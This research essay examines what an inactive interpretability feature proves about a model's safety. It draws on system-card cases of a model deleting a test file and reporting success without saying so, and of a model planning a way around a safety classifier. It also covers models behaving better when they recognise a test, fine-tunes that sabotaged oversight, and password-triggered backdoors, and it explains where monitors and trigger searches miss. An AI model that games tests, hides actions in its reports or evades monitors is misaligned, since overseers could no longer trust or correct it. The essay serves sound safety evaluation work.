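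In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its average activations when it made the trade with those in cases that they classed as refusals. Plots of the activations separated the two groups, and they take this as a sign that unlabelled activations can help to assess risk. But the features that differed most were for things like quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades. Such features would distinguish placing an order from not placing one even without any deception.

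### Two readings of silence in one system card

When a feature is silent where someone expected it to fire, either the concept was absent or the detector missed it. Anthropic's analysis of early versions of Mythos Preview contains an example of each interpretation.

One is the overly broad database search, where Anthropic took the silence of concerning features to suggest an accident.

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a passing test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired as it did so, but Anthropic found no feature indicating that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded.

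Here Anthropic blamed the autoencoder, because another tool gave the opposite result. This tool, an activation verbalizer, is a version of the model trained to write a short description of the activation at a single token. Its descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this", although the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder's dictionary may have been too small to learn a grading feature.

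Anthropic at least did not always choose the more comforting interpretation. In the case of the deleted test, it declined to take the silence at face value, even though doing so would have made the model look better.

The same calculation can justify both interpretations, given suitable inputs. For the search, suppose that before anyone checked the features, there was a 20% chance that the model had made it too broad on purpose. Suppose also that concerning features would fire on 80% of deliberately broad searches and stay silent on 95% of accidentally broad ones. Silence then lowers the chance that the model did it on purpose from 20% to 5%. For the deleted test, the instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so suppose there was already an 80% chance that the model represented a grader. If the dictionary had only a 40% chance of showing such a representation when it was present,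 and a 95% chance of staying silent when it was absent, silence lowers the probability only to 72%. If the verbalizer would mention grading in 90% of transcripts where the model represents a grader and in 20% of the others, its descriptions raise the probability from 72% to 92%.

Whether Anthropic was right to treat the cases differently therefore depends on numbers like these, which it does not give. The only evidence for the 80% detection rate for deliberate searches is indirect, since it comes from cheating features that fired later in the same transcript. If the dictionary might lack a feature for thinking about graders, it might also lack one for engineering an accident. With a detection rate of 40%, the chance that the search was deliberate would be about 14% instead of 5%.

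Other evidence about the search is mixed. The verbalizer produced the phrase "I accidentally saw the answer", which suggests an accident. But when the model wrote that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active, and Anthropic thinks the model may have represented this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The excuse could be about its use of the answer rather than the search.

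The verbalizer's error rate matters just as much. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but considers it solid evidence when the same concept appears at several tokens. Repetition adds little if every description has the same source of error, though. The instructions could be such a source here, because they mentioned a reward. If the verbalizer mentioned grading in 80% of such transcripts regardless of what the model was representing, the 72% would rise only to 74%.

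Anthropic also used the verbalizer to decide what features meant in a case where they did fire. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. The verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate, so Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a sense that doing so was wrong. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) is more cautious about a similar tool, saying that its descriptions are not reliable readouts of a model's internal thoughts.

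Positive controls could settle much of this. To check the search, researchers could instruct the model to search too broadly on purpose and see whether any of the concerning features fire. To check the deleted test, they could use transcripts in which the model openly discusses its grader. If no suitable latent fires even there, the dictionary probably lacks one, and its silence elsewhere isn't evidence that the model wasn't considering the grader. Researchers would also need to apply the verbalizer in both kinds of case, because if they use it only when silence surprises them, they will find the detector's failures only where they already suspected something.

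### Whether the tests bring the disposition out

In the worked example, two thirds of the remaining danger came from models whose disposition no test had brought out. A limited number of tests can miss a disposition if the model misbehaves rarely enough. To see whether Mythos Preview could deliberately act at a low rate, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, it should have done so about 40 times. It did so 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, twice when the prompt only contained a random string, and never in three other conditions, including one with varied coding tasks. This is some evidence that the model could not keep its misbehaviour rare by choosing at random when to misbehave. But a model that misbehaves only in a rare situation doesn't need randomness, and tests could still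 miss it.

A model might also recognise the tests, and behave honestly in them because it expects to be caught.

Anthropic uses "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model represents its situation as a test, and calls it unverbalized when those signs appear in the activations but not in the model's writing. To measure it in Mythos Preview, researchers took transcripts from an automated audit, removed those that openly mentioned evaluation, and applied the verbalizer at the start of each model turn. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unverbalized, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In 465 internal coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, they found it in only seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real deployments where more is at stake.

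The 7.6% was spread unevenly. Rates were particularly high in scenarios about the model's own shutdown, agents with a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations, and agents that stumble on unethical or dangerous information, which are the scenarios most likely to bring out a dangerous disposition. An even spread would hardly affect the tests, because the model would fail to recognise most of them. But suppose that only 10 of 1,000 scenarios give a model a reason to deceive its operators, and that it recognises nine of those ten. Those nine add less than one percentage point to the overall rate but leave only one useful test.

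Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios with high rates and the rest. This is only mildly reassuring, because if recognising a test makes the model behave better, that effect could have raised the scores in those scenarios to the level of the others.

A more direct approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see what changes. Researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three directions, found by contrasting prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Under this steering, the model mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperating with human misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet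 4.6 did without steering.

These results suggest that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but that this recognition isn't hiding deception on a large scale. However, the experiment could only remove the awareness that lies along the three directions. Anthropic had also built a probe by contrasting prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. If the steering directions are similarly imperfect, the model could still have recognised many of the tests.

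In experiments on Mythos 5, Anthropic compared audit scenarios with real coding sessions using a probe that combined three directions, a tool similar to the verbalizer, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another. For scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probe's scores were similar to those for real use, while the other two measures were markedly higher. A developer with only the probe would have concluded that the model couldn't tell these tests from deployment. A claim that the model did not recognise a test can therefore be wrong in the same ways as a claim that it did not represent deception.

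The steering results were also less clear for Mythos 5. Only one of the three directions both reduced talk of evaluation and increased misbehaviour. Steering with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, affected misbehaviour about as much or less. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing its awareness of the test. Anthropic steered Mythos 5 much more gently than Mythos Preview and chose 200 scenarios in which the model often mentioned evaluation, so the two models' effect sizes aren't comparable.

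Anthropic nevertheless remains fairly confident that it can test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems. It has realistic data for the internal uses that worry it most, earlier models' behaviour in deployment has broadly matched their test results, and suppressing the awareness changed little. The match with deployment is the strongest reason because it doesn't depend on internal measurements, although a new model could behave differently in deployment than in tests.

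Making the tests more realistic may help only up to a point. All of Anthropic's measures of awareness rose with how suspicious a scenario was, and some scenarios would look suspicious however well they were built, such as one where an agent finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about escaping its sandbox. The model's behaviour in such a test may still be representative if it would also suspect a test in a real case. Otherwise, the test could miss the disposition it is meant to detect. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

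## The toxic persona feature as a test case

Latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent in OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, is one of the most thoroughly tested features. Wang and colleagues found that it becomes more active when a model turns malicious, and that steering with it can cause or reduce malicious behavior. If any single latent's inactivity is good evidence of safety, this one's should be.

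### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

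GPT-4o wrote the training data, which had 6,000 questions per domain, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle kind, while training on correct answers did not.

Wang and colleagues explain this through personas. Text from the internet teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious person is likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice pushes the model towards a malicious persona, and the model picks up that persona's other habits too. In one test of this explanation, they steered GPT-4o with latent #10 before any fine-tuning. The model then assigned higher probability to the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset, and lower probability to the answers in nearly all the correct-advice datasets. Training on bad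 advice can therefore reduce the model's training error just by making the latent more active.

### How the researchers found the latent

Wang and colleagues ran their autoencoder on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked its 2.1 million latents by their average rise in activation across nine misaligned models. Eight of these models were trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They kept the top 1,000 latents as candidates, and the toxic persona latent ranked tenth.

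A latent's activation could rise as a side effect of fine-tuning without causing misalignment, so the researchers tested each candidate by steering the original GPT-4o with it, using a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. They then tried each one at 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Finally, they selected the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

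Latent #10 was the strongest of the ten. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When offered one wish, the model's answer was "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that this removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but less of it from a model trained on bad legal advice. Either something besides latent #10 keeps the legal model misaligned, or the researchers could not steer hard enough without making its answers incoherent. Either way, the experiment does not show that the latent is necessary for misalignment.

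### How well it separates good models from bad ones

The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. But they had not used the models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the rise separated those from the aligned models too.

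The 17 bad datasets consist of one of insecure code and two kinds of wrong advice in each of eight domains. The latent detected all 17, but if it had an independent 84% chance of detecting each one, it would still do so about one time in 20. It could therefore have a perfect record here and still miss a fair number of other cases. The datasets are also very similar, since GPT-4o wrote all the answers and the researchers trained the same release of GPT-4o on them.

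The most impressive results come from mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misaligned answers appeared when insecure code made up 75% of the data, or when subtly wrong health advice made up 25%. In both cases, the activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

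They describe this as a possible early warning. "Early" means at a smaller share of bad data, not earlier in training, because the comparison is between separately trained models. It is unclear whether the models trained on 5% bad data were dangerous. They may have misbehaved too rarely for the 44 prompts to reveal it, or the latent may have responded to the bad data without any change in how the models were disposed to behave. Either way, the latent was more sensitive to this kind of training than the behavioural test was.

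Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct health advice to try to repair it, the misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but latent #10 did not return to its original level. The repaired model was also more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with correct code. A developer who looked only at the misalignment score could easily have missed this remaining problem.

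### What the misalignment score leaves out

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as misaligned. A grader model scored each answer for malice from 1 to 5, and only answers scoring 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Those answers had to show an intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical. The researchers replaced refusals and garbled, irrelevant or satirical answers with new samples. A coding assistant that politely claims to have run a test it never ran might therefore not count as misaligned.

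Wang and colleagues examined a case close to this one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In these examples, the model passed coding tests by editing them, skipping them or hard-coding the answers. The resulting model scored 0% on misalignment. It did, however, become more likely to:

- state answers that it could only have obtained with tools it lacked,
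- remove safety oversight that stood in the way of its objective,
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

Latent #10 was significantly more active in this model than in models trained on secure code, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. This counts in the latent's favour, because it responded to a problem the researchers had not used to find it.

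The choice of threshold matters, though, when a model's reading is intermediate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latent rises by at most 0.1 in good models, by 0.3 in the reward hacker and by at least 0.6 in the malicious models. A threshold of 0.5 separates the good models from the malicious ones but classifies the reward hacker as safe. A threshold of 0.2 flags both the reward hacker and the malicious models but leaves less room for ordinary variation among good models.

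The steering results show a more serious gap. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 increased oversight sabotage and invented facts, but it did not increase false claims that depended on missing tools. A different latent, which fires on conversations where one character deceives another, was the second most effective at increasing those claims. The researchers found it only after repeating their search with the new tests. The coding assistant that hides a security flaw is closer to this kind of deception than to villainous answers about ruling the world.

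Models trained on data written by people are harder to interpret. Within five to ten training steps, some of them gave answers that were both incoherent and misaligned, while latent #10 stayed fairly inactive. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different phenomenon. Models trained on flawed human data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on sound data, and misalignment was below 1% in the standard GPT-4o checkpoints that met the coherence limit. But answers can be harmful without being malicious. When asked how to put out a pan of burning oil, one of these models warned against water but suggested flour, which can itself catch fire.

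The measure also misses problems the starting model already had. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and 7% of its answers were misaligned before any further fine-tuning. About half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. The researchers measure how much latent #10 rises from the starting model, so the starting model scores zero by definition, even when its answers are misaligned.

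### What the other latents add

Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction, with labels such as "sarcastic advice", "understatement" and "scathing review". They are linked to different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with latent #10 makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but does not make it less accurate, whereas steering with the satire latent, #31, produces factual errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm, while those fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the latent for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from steering with any single latent.

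Checking all ten would therefore cover more than checking latent #10 alone. But the researchers chose all ten for their effect on the same misalignment score, so the group can leave out latents that affect behavior the score doesn't measure. For example, it leaves out the latent for characters deceiving each other, which had a strong effect on tool deception.

A safety check might also need to look for latents that should be active. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour looks at the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, #-1, is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Steering to restore it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best repaired the misaligned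 models did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when steered downwards. Dupré la Tour concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic and sarcastic latents drive it.

Low activation of the toxic persona latent (#10) does not show that the assistant latent (#-1) is still activating normally. Developers could report both, but nobody has shown how a model behaves when the assistant latent's activation is low and the toxic persona latent's is normal.

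### Replications in other models

Persona features can also cause misalignment in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on bad medical, legal and security advice, which made between 17% and 35% of their answers misaligned. From the features that changed most, they selected 126 with relevant labels and steered with each, and 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, more than the 35% that fine-tuning produced. Qwen's strongest feature made only 16% misaligned. Features picked at random from the same pool in three of the models had almost no effect.

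Two of their other results make it harder to interpret an inactive feature. How much a feature's activation rose after fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused under steering, so a small rise does not show that a feature is unimportant. Some features that were good at causing misalignment were also poor at removing it, and the strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned models across the different domains. Evidently a feature can cause misalignment without being what sustains it in a given model, and finding the feature inactive in such a model would be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

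A feature can also become more active without coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features, then fine-tuned models on them. The intended feature became more active in 21 cases, but training on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material did produce misalignment, in up to about 10% of answers. A monitor that tracks a persona feature may therefore flag some harmless training runs.

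Researchers using other methods have found similar directions. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, each of which is a difference in means for a character trait. For the trait "evil", they compared activations under system prompts asking the model to be evil or kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can automate this process from a short description of the trait, then use the vector to monitor or steer a model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model broadly along such vectors. This makes it less likely that the persona shift in GPT-4o is a quirk of OpenAI's dictionary. But someone has to think of a trait before making a vector for it, so monitoring an "evil" vector may not detect a model that deceives politely.

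In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues also found a single direction that they could remove from many different misaligned models to make them more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), their later paper, offers a reason why different models would share this direction. General misalignment has a lower training error than a narrow version of the same flaw and is more robust to small disturbances. Training that goes wrong by accident should therefore tend to produce the general kind, which should help a detector like latent #10. But narrow misalignment is still possible, and a model that had learned only to put security holes in code might not activate the toxic persona latent at all.

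*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to evidence of necessity. In the one model it studies, a small set of persona directions exists before any harmful fine-tuning, and keeping those directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevents broad misalignment. This result concerns a subspace rather than one latent, and it doesn't establish whether narrow misalignment also depends on those directions.

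*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival to the persona explanation, arguing that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. In its experiments, models trained on insecure code gave questionnaire answers near the top of the scale, while the original models gave more structured answers when they played toxic characters. If the insecure-code models were simply playing a toxic character, we would expect the answers to be more alike. The evidence is behavioural, and a model could both collapse in this way and adopt a toxic persona. But if collapse can also occur without a toxic character taking over, monitoring latent #10 could miss it.

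### What its silence supports

The strongest claim that this evidence permits is narrow:

> A developer fine-tunes the August 2024 release of GPT-4o on about 6,000 model-written examples of advice or code. The average activation of latent #10 over Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts rises no more than it did in their models trained on correct examples. So the fine-tuning probably has not made the model broadly malicious in the way that training on bad advice does.

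The likelihood ratio could be large for that kind of danger, because the latent's activation rose in every known case, and it took less bad data to raise it than to change the result of the behavioural test. The conclusion is still only probable, because the known cases are few and similar, and an average can hide rare malicious behaviour.

The nearest claim that the evidence does not support is that, given the same model, prompts and reading, the fine-tuning has not made the model deceptive. Latent #10 rose in the reward-hacking GPT-4o, which was more deceptive, but this is a single example with an intermediate reading, and steering with the latent did not increase tool deception. Before making the claim, a developer would need to measure how often latent #10 rises in models that deceive their users but are not malicious in any other way.

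## Searching for inputs that activate a silent feature

Suppose a feature stays below its threshold in 30,000 test sessions. The developer could report exactly that, or could go further and claim that the feature will rarely fire in deployment, or even that no input can make it fire. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on this sample | A complete record of the readings | One reading in the sample above the threshold |
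| Rarely active on this distribution | Many independent random samples from the distribution | Too many activations in a fresh sample |
| Never active on any input | A proof or, failing that, a thorough search for a counterexample | A single activating input |

A claim that a feature is never active makes more sense if the feature is narrow, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, or if the claim covers only a limited set of inputs. The claim would be odd for a general deception feature, since a spy novel should activate it.

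### What zero activations rule out

If a feature fires on a share p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n independent random inputs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a silent sample leaves open at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After 30,000 silent sessions, the feature could still fire in up to 1 session in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 activations in ten million sessions. To lower that bound to one activation in ten million sessions, the developer would need 30 million silent sessions, three times as many as in the deployment.

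The formula assumes independent samples, but readings from a language model often aren't. The invented inactivity claim about latent #10 covered 440 responses, ten for each of 44 prompts. If the responses contain 88,000 tokens, treating the tokens as independent gives an upper bound on the firing rate of about 1 token in 29,000. But if the prompt largely determines whether the feature fires, ten responses to the same prompt provide little more information than one. The sample size is then effectively 44, and the feature could fire on up to 6.6% of such prompts. This figure also assumes that the prompts were drawn at random from some larger set, but Wang and colleagues chose them because they might bring out misalignment.

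The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a feature fires whenever the model has access to a live payment system, which happens in 1 in 100,000 test sessions but 1 in 100 real ones. A test of 30,000 sessions has a 74% chance of including no such case. Ten million real sessions would then produce about 100,000 activations, a hundred times as many as the bound seemed to allow.

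*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests testing on a distribution so wide that every possible deployment input has at least some probability. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in this wide distribution, the feature's activation rate in deployment is at most 1,000 times its rate in the wide distribution. But to use this bound to show that the deployment rate is below 1 in ten million, testers would have to show that the wide-distribution rate is below 1 in ten billion, which would take 30 billion samples in which the feature stays silent.

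### Estimating rates too low to sample

Wu and Hilton compare two ways to estimate such rates with far fewer samples. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, and gives each hit less weight to compensate. Suppose a feature activates on 1 in a million inputs from the original distribution and 1 in 100 from the new one. Among 10,000 new samples, about 100 will be hits, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 samples gives the correct rate of 1 in a million.

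The second, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the resulting activations, and calculates how often this distribution would produce the event. In the better of the two versions Wu and Hilton tried, they split each activation into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder, then paired every component with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones. The pairing assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

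They tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how likely a model was to give a particular token the highest score. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the researchers obtained them from 4.3 billion runs of the model. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

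However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. A developer testing a safety feature could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the feature is silent. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 activations reach the first level, 1 in 10 of those reach the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the ninth level is 1 in a billion. At each level,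 the method discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest. These activations come from a fitted distribution, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

The new method often did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, which tends to overestimate. But extrapolation could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as one would want for an inactivity claim. Both studies examined output tokens in small models. The methods might also work for latents, since a latent crossing its threshold is an event in activation space, but neither study tested this.

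Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts for much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, and studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. In their forecasting model, the size of that probability's exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is about 1 in 60.

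They tested this on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and always drew the queries for both from the same distribution.

To make such a forecast about a latent, researchers would need a measurement that varies below the threshold. If the latent's own value is zero on almost every input, they could instead use the value the encoder computes before setting negative numbers to zero. This might work for a feature that responds gradually to related inputs, but it would fail for one that responds only to an exact password, because its values on other inputs might not reveal that the password exists.

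### Ways to search for an activating input

Researchers can test the claim that no input activates a feature by searching for one that does. The simplest way is to run the model over a large body of text and record the strongest activations. A single scan covers thousands of features, so it takes little compute per feature, but it can find only inputs that are in the text.

Another way is to ask a language model to write candidate inputs. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each feature's label and its strongest examples from a large text collection. Counting only reasonably fluent prompts, GPT-4o's prompts activated the feature more strongly than those examples for just 17% of the Gemma features tested. Wrong labels were part of the problem, including one for a feature that mostly fires on the number 1.

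A third option is to use the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the feature. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use them to find prompts with a high value of:

```
activation − λ × (average surprise per token)
```

The surprise of a token is high if a language model considers it unlikely given the preceding text, so a larger λ favours more natural prompts. The search works as follows:

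1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score most, and list the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a token from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each of eight values of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt to help the search escape dead ends.

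This means testing 76,800 variants, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For a sparse autoencoder latent, the search must also use the encoder's value before the cut-off, because a latent that stays at zero provides no gradient.

Researchers can also search over embeddings, the vectors that a language model turns tokens into. They adjust these vectors freely to maximise the feature's activation, then replace each one with the nearest real token. Adjusting continuous numbers is easier than swapping words, but the best vector may lie midway between the vectors of two unrelated words. Thompson and colleagues note that the activation can drop sharply when real tokens replace the vectors. This kind of search doesn't refute a claim about text until someone finds actual text that activates the feature.

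Gradient-guided token search often produces stronger activations than the alternatives. Graham and colleagues tested a version in which a second model periodically rewrote parts of the prompt. Counting only fluent prompts, this version produced stronger activations than GPT-4o's prompts on 99% of the Gemma features and stronger activations than examples from existing text on 97%.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared four search methods on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, with each run taking about 80 seconds. Their own method first builds promising prompts from the model's predictions, then improves them with gradients, keeping several groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on the same prompt. It beat each of the other three methods on 70% to 84% of latents.

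The ranking of methods depends on what counts as success. Graham and colleagues counted only fluent prompts and found that Thompson and colleagues' search beat a version without the fluency penalty on 92% of features. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and let the version without the penalty search from six independent starting points. In their comparison, Thompson and colleagues' search won on only 37% of latents.

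### When the search finds an input

A single activating string, even a nonsensical one, refutes the claim that no input activates the feature. But it may not affect a claim about how often the feature fires in deployment. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten tokens picked at random have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of forming a particular string. Ordinary users might never type such a string, although an attacker who knew it could paste it in. Jones and colleagues also note that searches for harmful behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice.

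Researchers can make the claim more relevant by limiting it to fluent text. In a standard text collection, 12-token passages have an average surprise of 3.7 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Below that limit, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text did slightly better than their search at finding inputs that align with random directions. The search outperformed scanning mostly on stranger text.

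A nonsense prompt can still show what a feature responds to. Cardoso and colleagues had raters judge prompts found with and without a fluency penalty. Even without the penalty, prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the strongest existing example were mostly easy to interpret. Weaker activations were harder to interpret, and some may come from interference between directions. If a deception feature barely crosses its threshold on a jumble of punctuation, the most likely explanation may be that the threshold is too low.

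An activating prompt shows that the detector can fire, but not that the model does anything harmful, since the prompt might simply contain several words for lying. If the detector has never fired, we can't tell whether it is able to.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that no input activates a feature unless the same search method usually succeeds on features that some input is known to activate. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times, from different random starts, on a neuron in Pythia that responds to common phrases such as "for example". The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. If a developer had set the threshold at 5 and done only the worst of these runs, they would have wrongly concluded that no input activates the neuron.

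Cardoso and colleagues found similar variation for the search without a fluency penalty. When they repeated that search from the same starting prompt, the typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the strongest activation in existing text. Prompts that the model had written were better starting points than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

Repeating the search can help if it gets stuck in different places each time, but not if it never gets a signal to guide it. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. Thompson and colleagues' method recovered the one-word password "flower" in 5.1% of cases, and never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If one correct word has no effect by itself, a search that changes one token at a time is no more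 likely to keep it than a wrong one.

In another experiment, the model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues searched for prompts that produced wrong answers but recovered none of these triggers. When they instead trained a probe to recognise the trigger and searched for prompts that activated the probe, nearly all the prompts they found made the model answer wrongly. An internal direction can therefore be a much better search target than the model's output. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

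The searcher's past success rate determines how much a failed search should lower the estimated chance that an input can activate a feature. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some input within the search's limits activates the feature. If the searcher succeeds on 95% of comparable features known to be reachable, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If the success rate is 5.1%, as it was for the one-word password, the chance falls only to 49%. If the searcher has never succeeded on a comparable case, a failure is almost no evidence that the feature is unreachable.

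These records may not apply to the features that matter most. Graham and colleagues left out latents that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, which probably excludes features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The prompts were also short. Cardoso and colleagues used ten-token prompts, and Graham and colleagues' tasks ranged from 10 to 100 tokens, but a coding session in which a model has reason to deceive someone may run to thousands. A fairer positive control would use features that fire rarely and need long contexts, and would not tell the searchers which inputs activate them.

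### What formal verification can bound

Formal verification could in principle replace the search with a proof, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why this is infeasible for a verifier that can only run the model and observe the results. In the worst case, such a verifier has to try every input, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs alone.

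A verifier that uses the model's weights can do better, but its bounds are often too loose. One kind, a Lipschitz bound, limits how much a change in the input can change the result. The bound for the whole model is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each of 26 layers could at most double a difference, the model's bound would allow the difference to grow by a factor of about 67 million, even if no real input came close. According to the same paper, training a model to have tight bounds would prevent it from focusing its attention as sharply as many tasks require.

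Some bounds are easy to prove for a model of any size. Suppose an autoencoder reads activations that the model has scaled to a length of 64, and a latent's encoder vector has length 1. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the latent can't exceed 64 plus its constant b_i on any input. But if b_i is near zero and the threshold is 1, this bound is too high to rule out an input that activates the latent.

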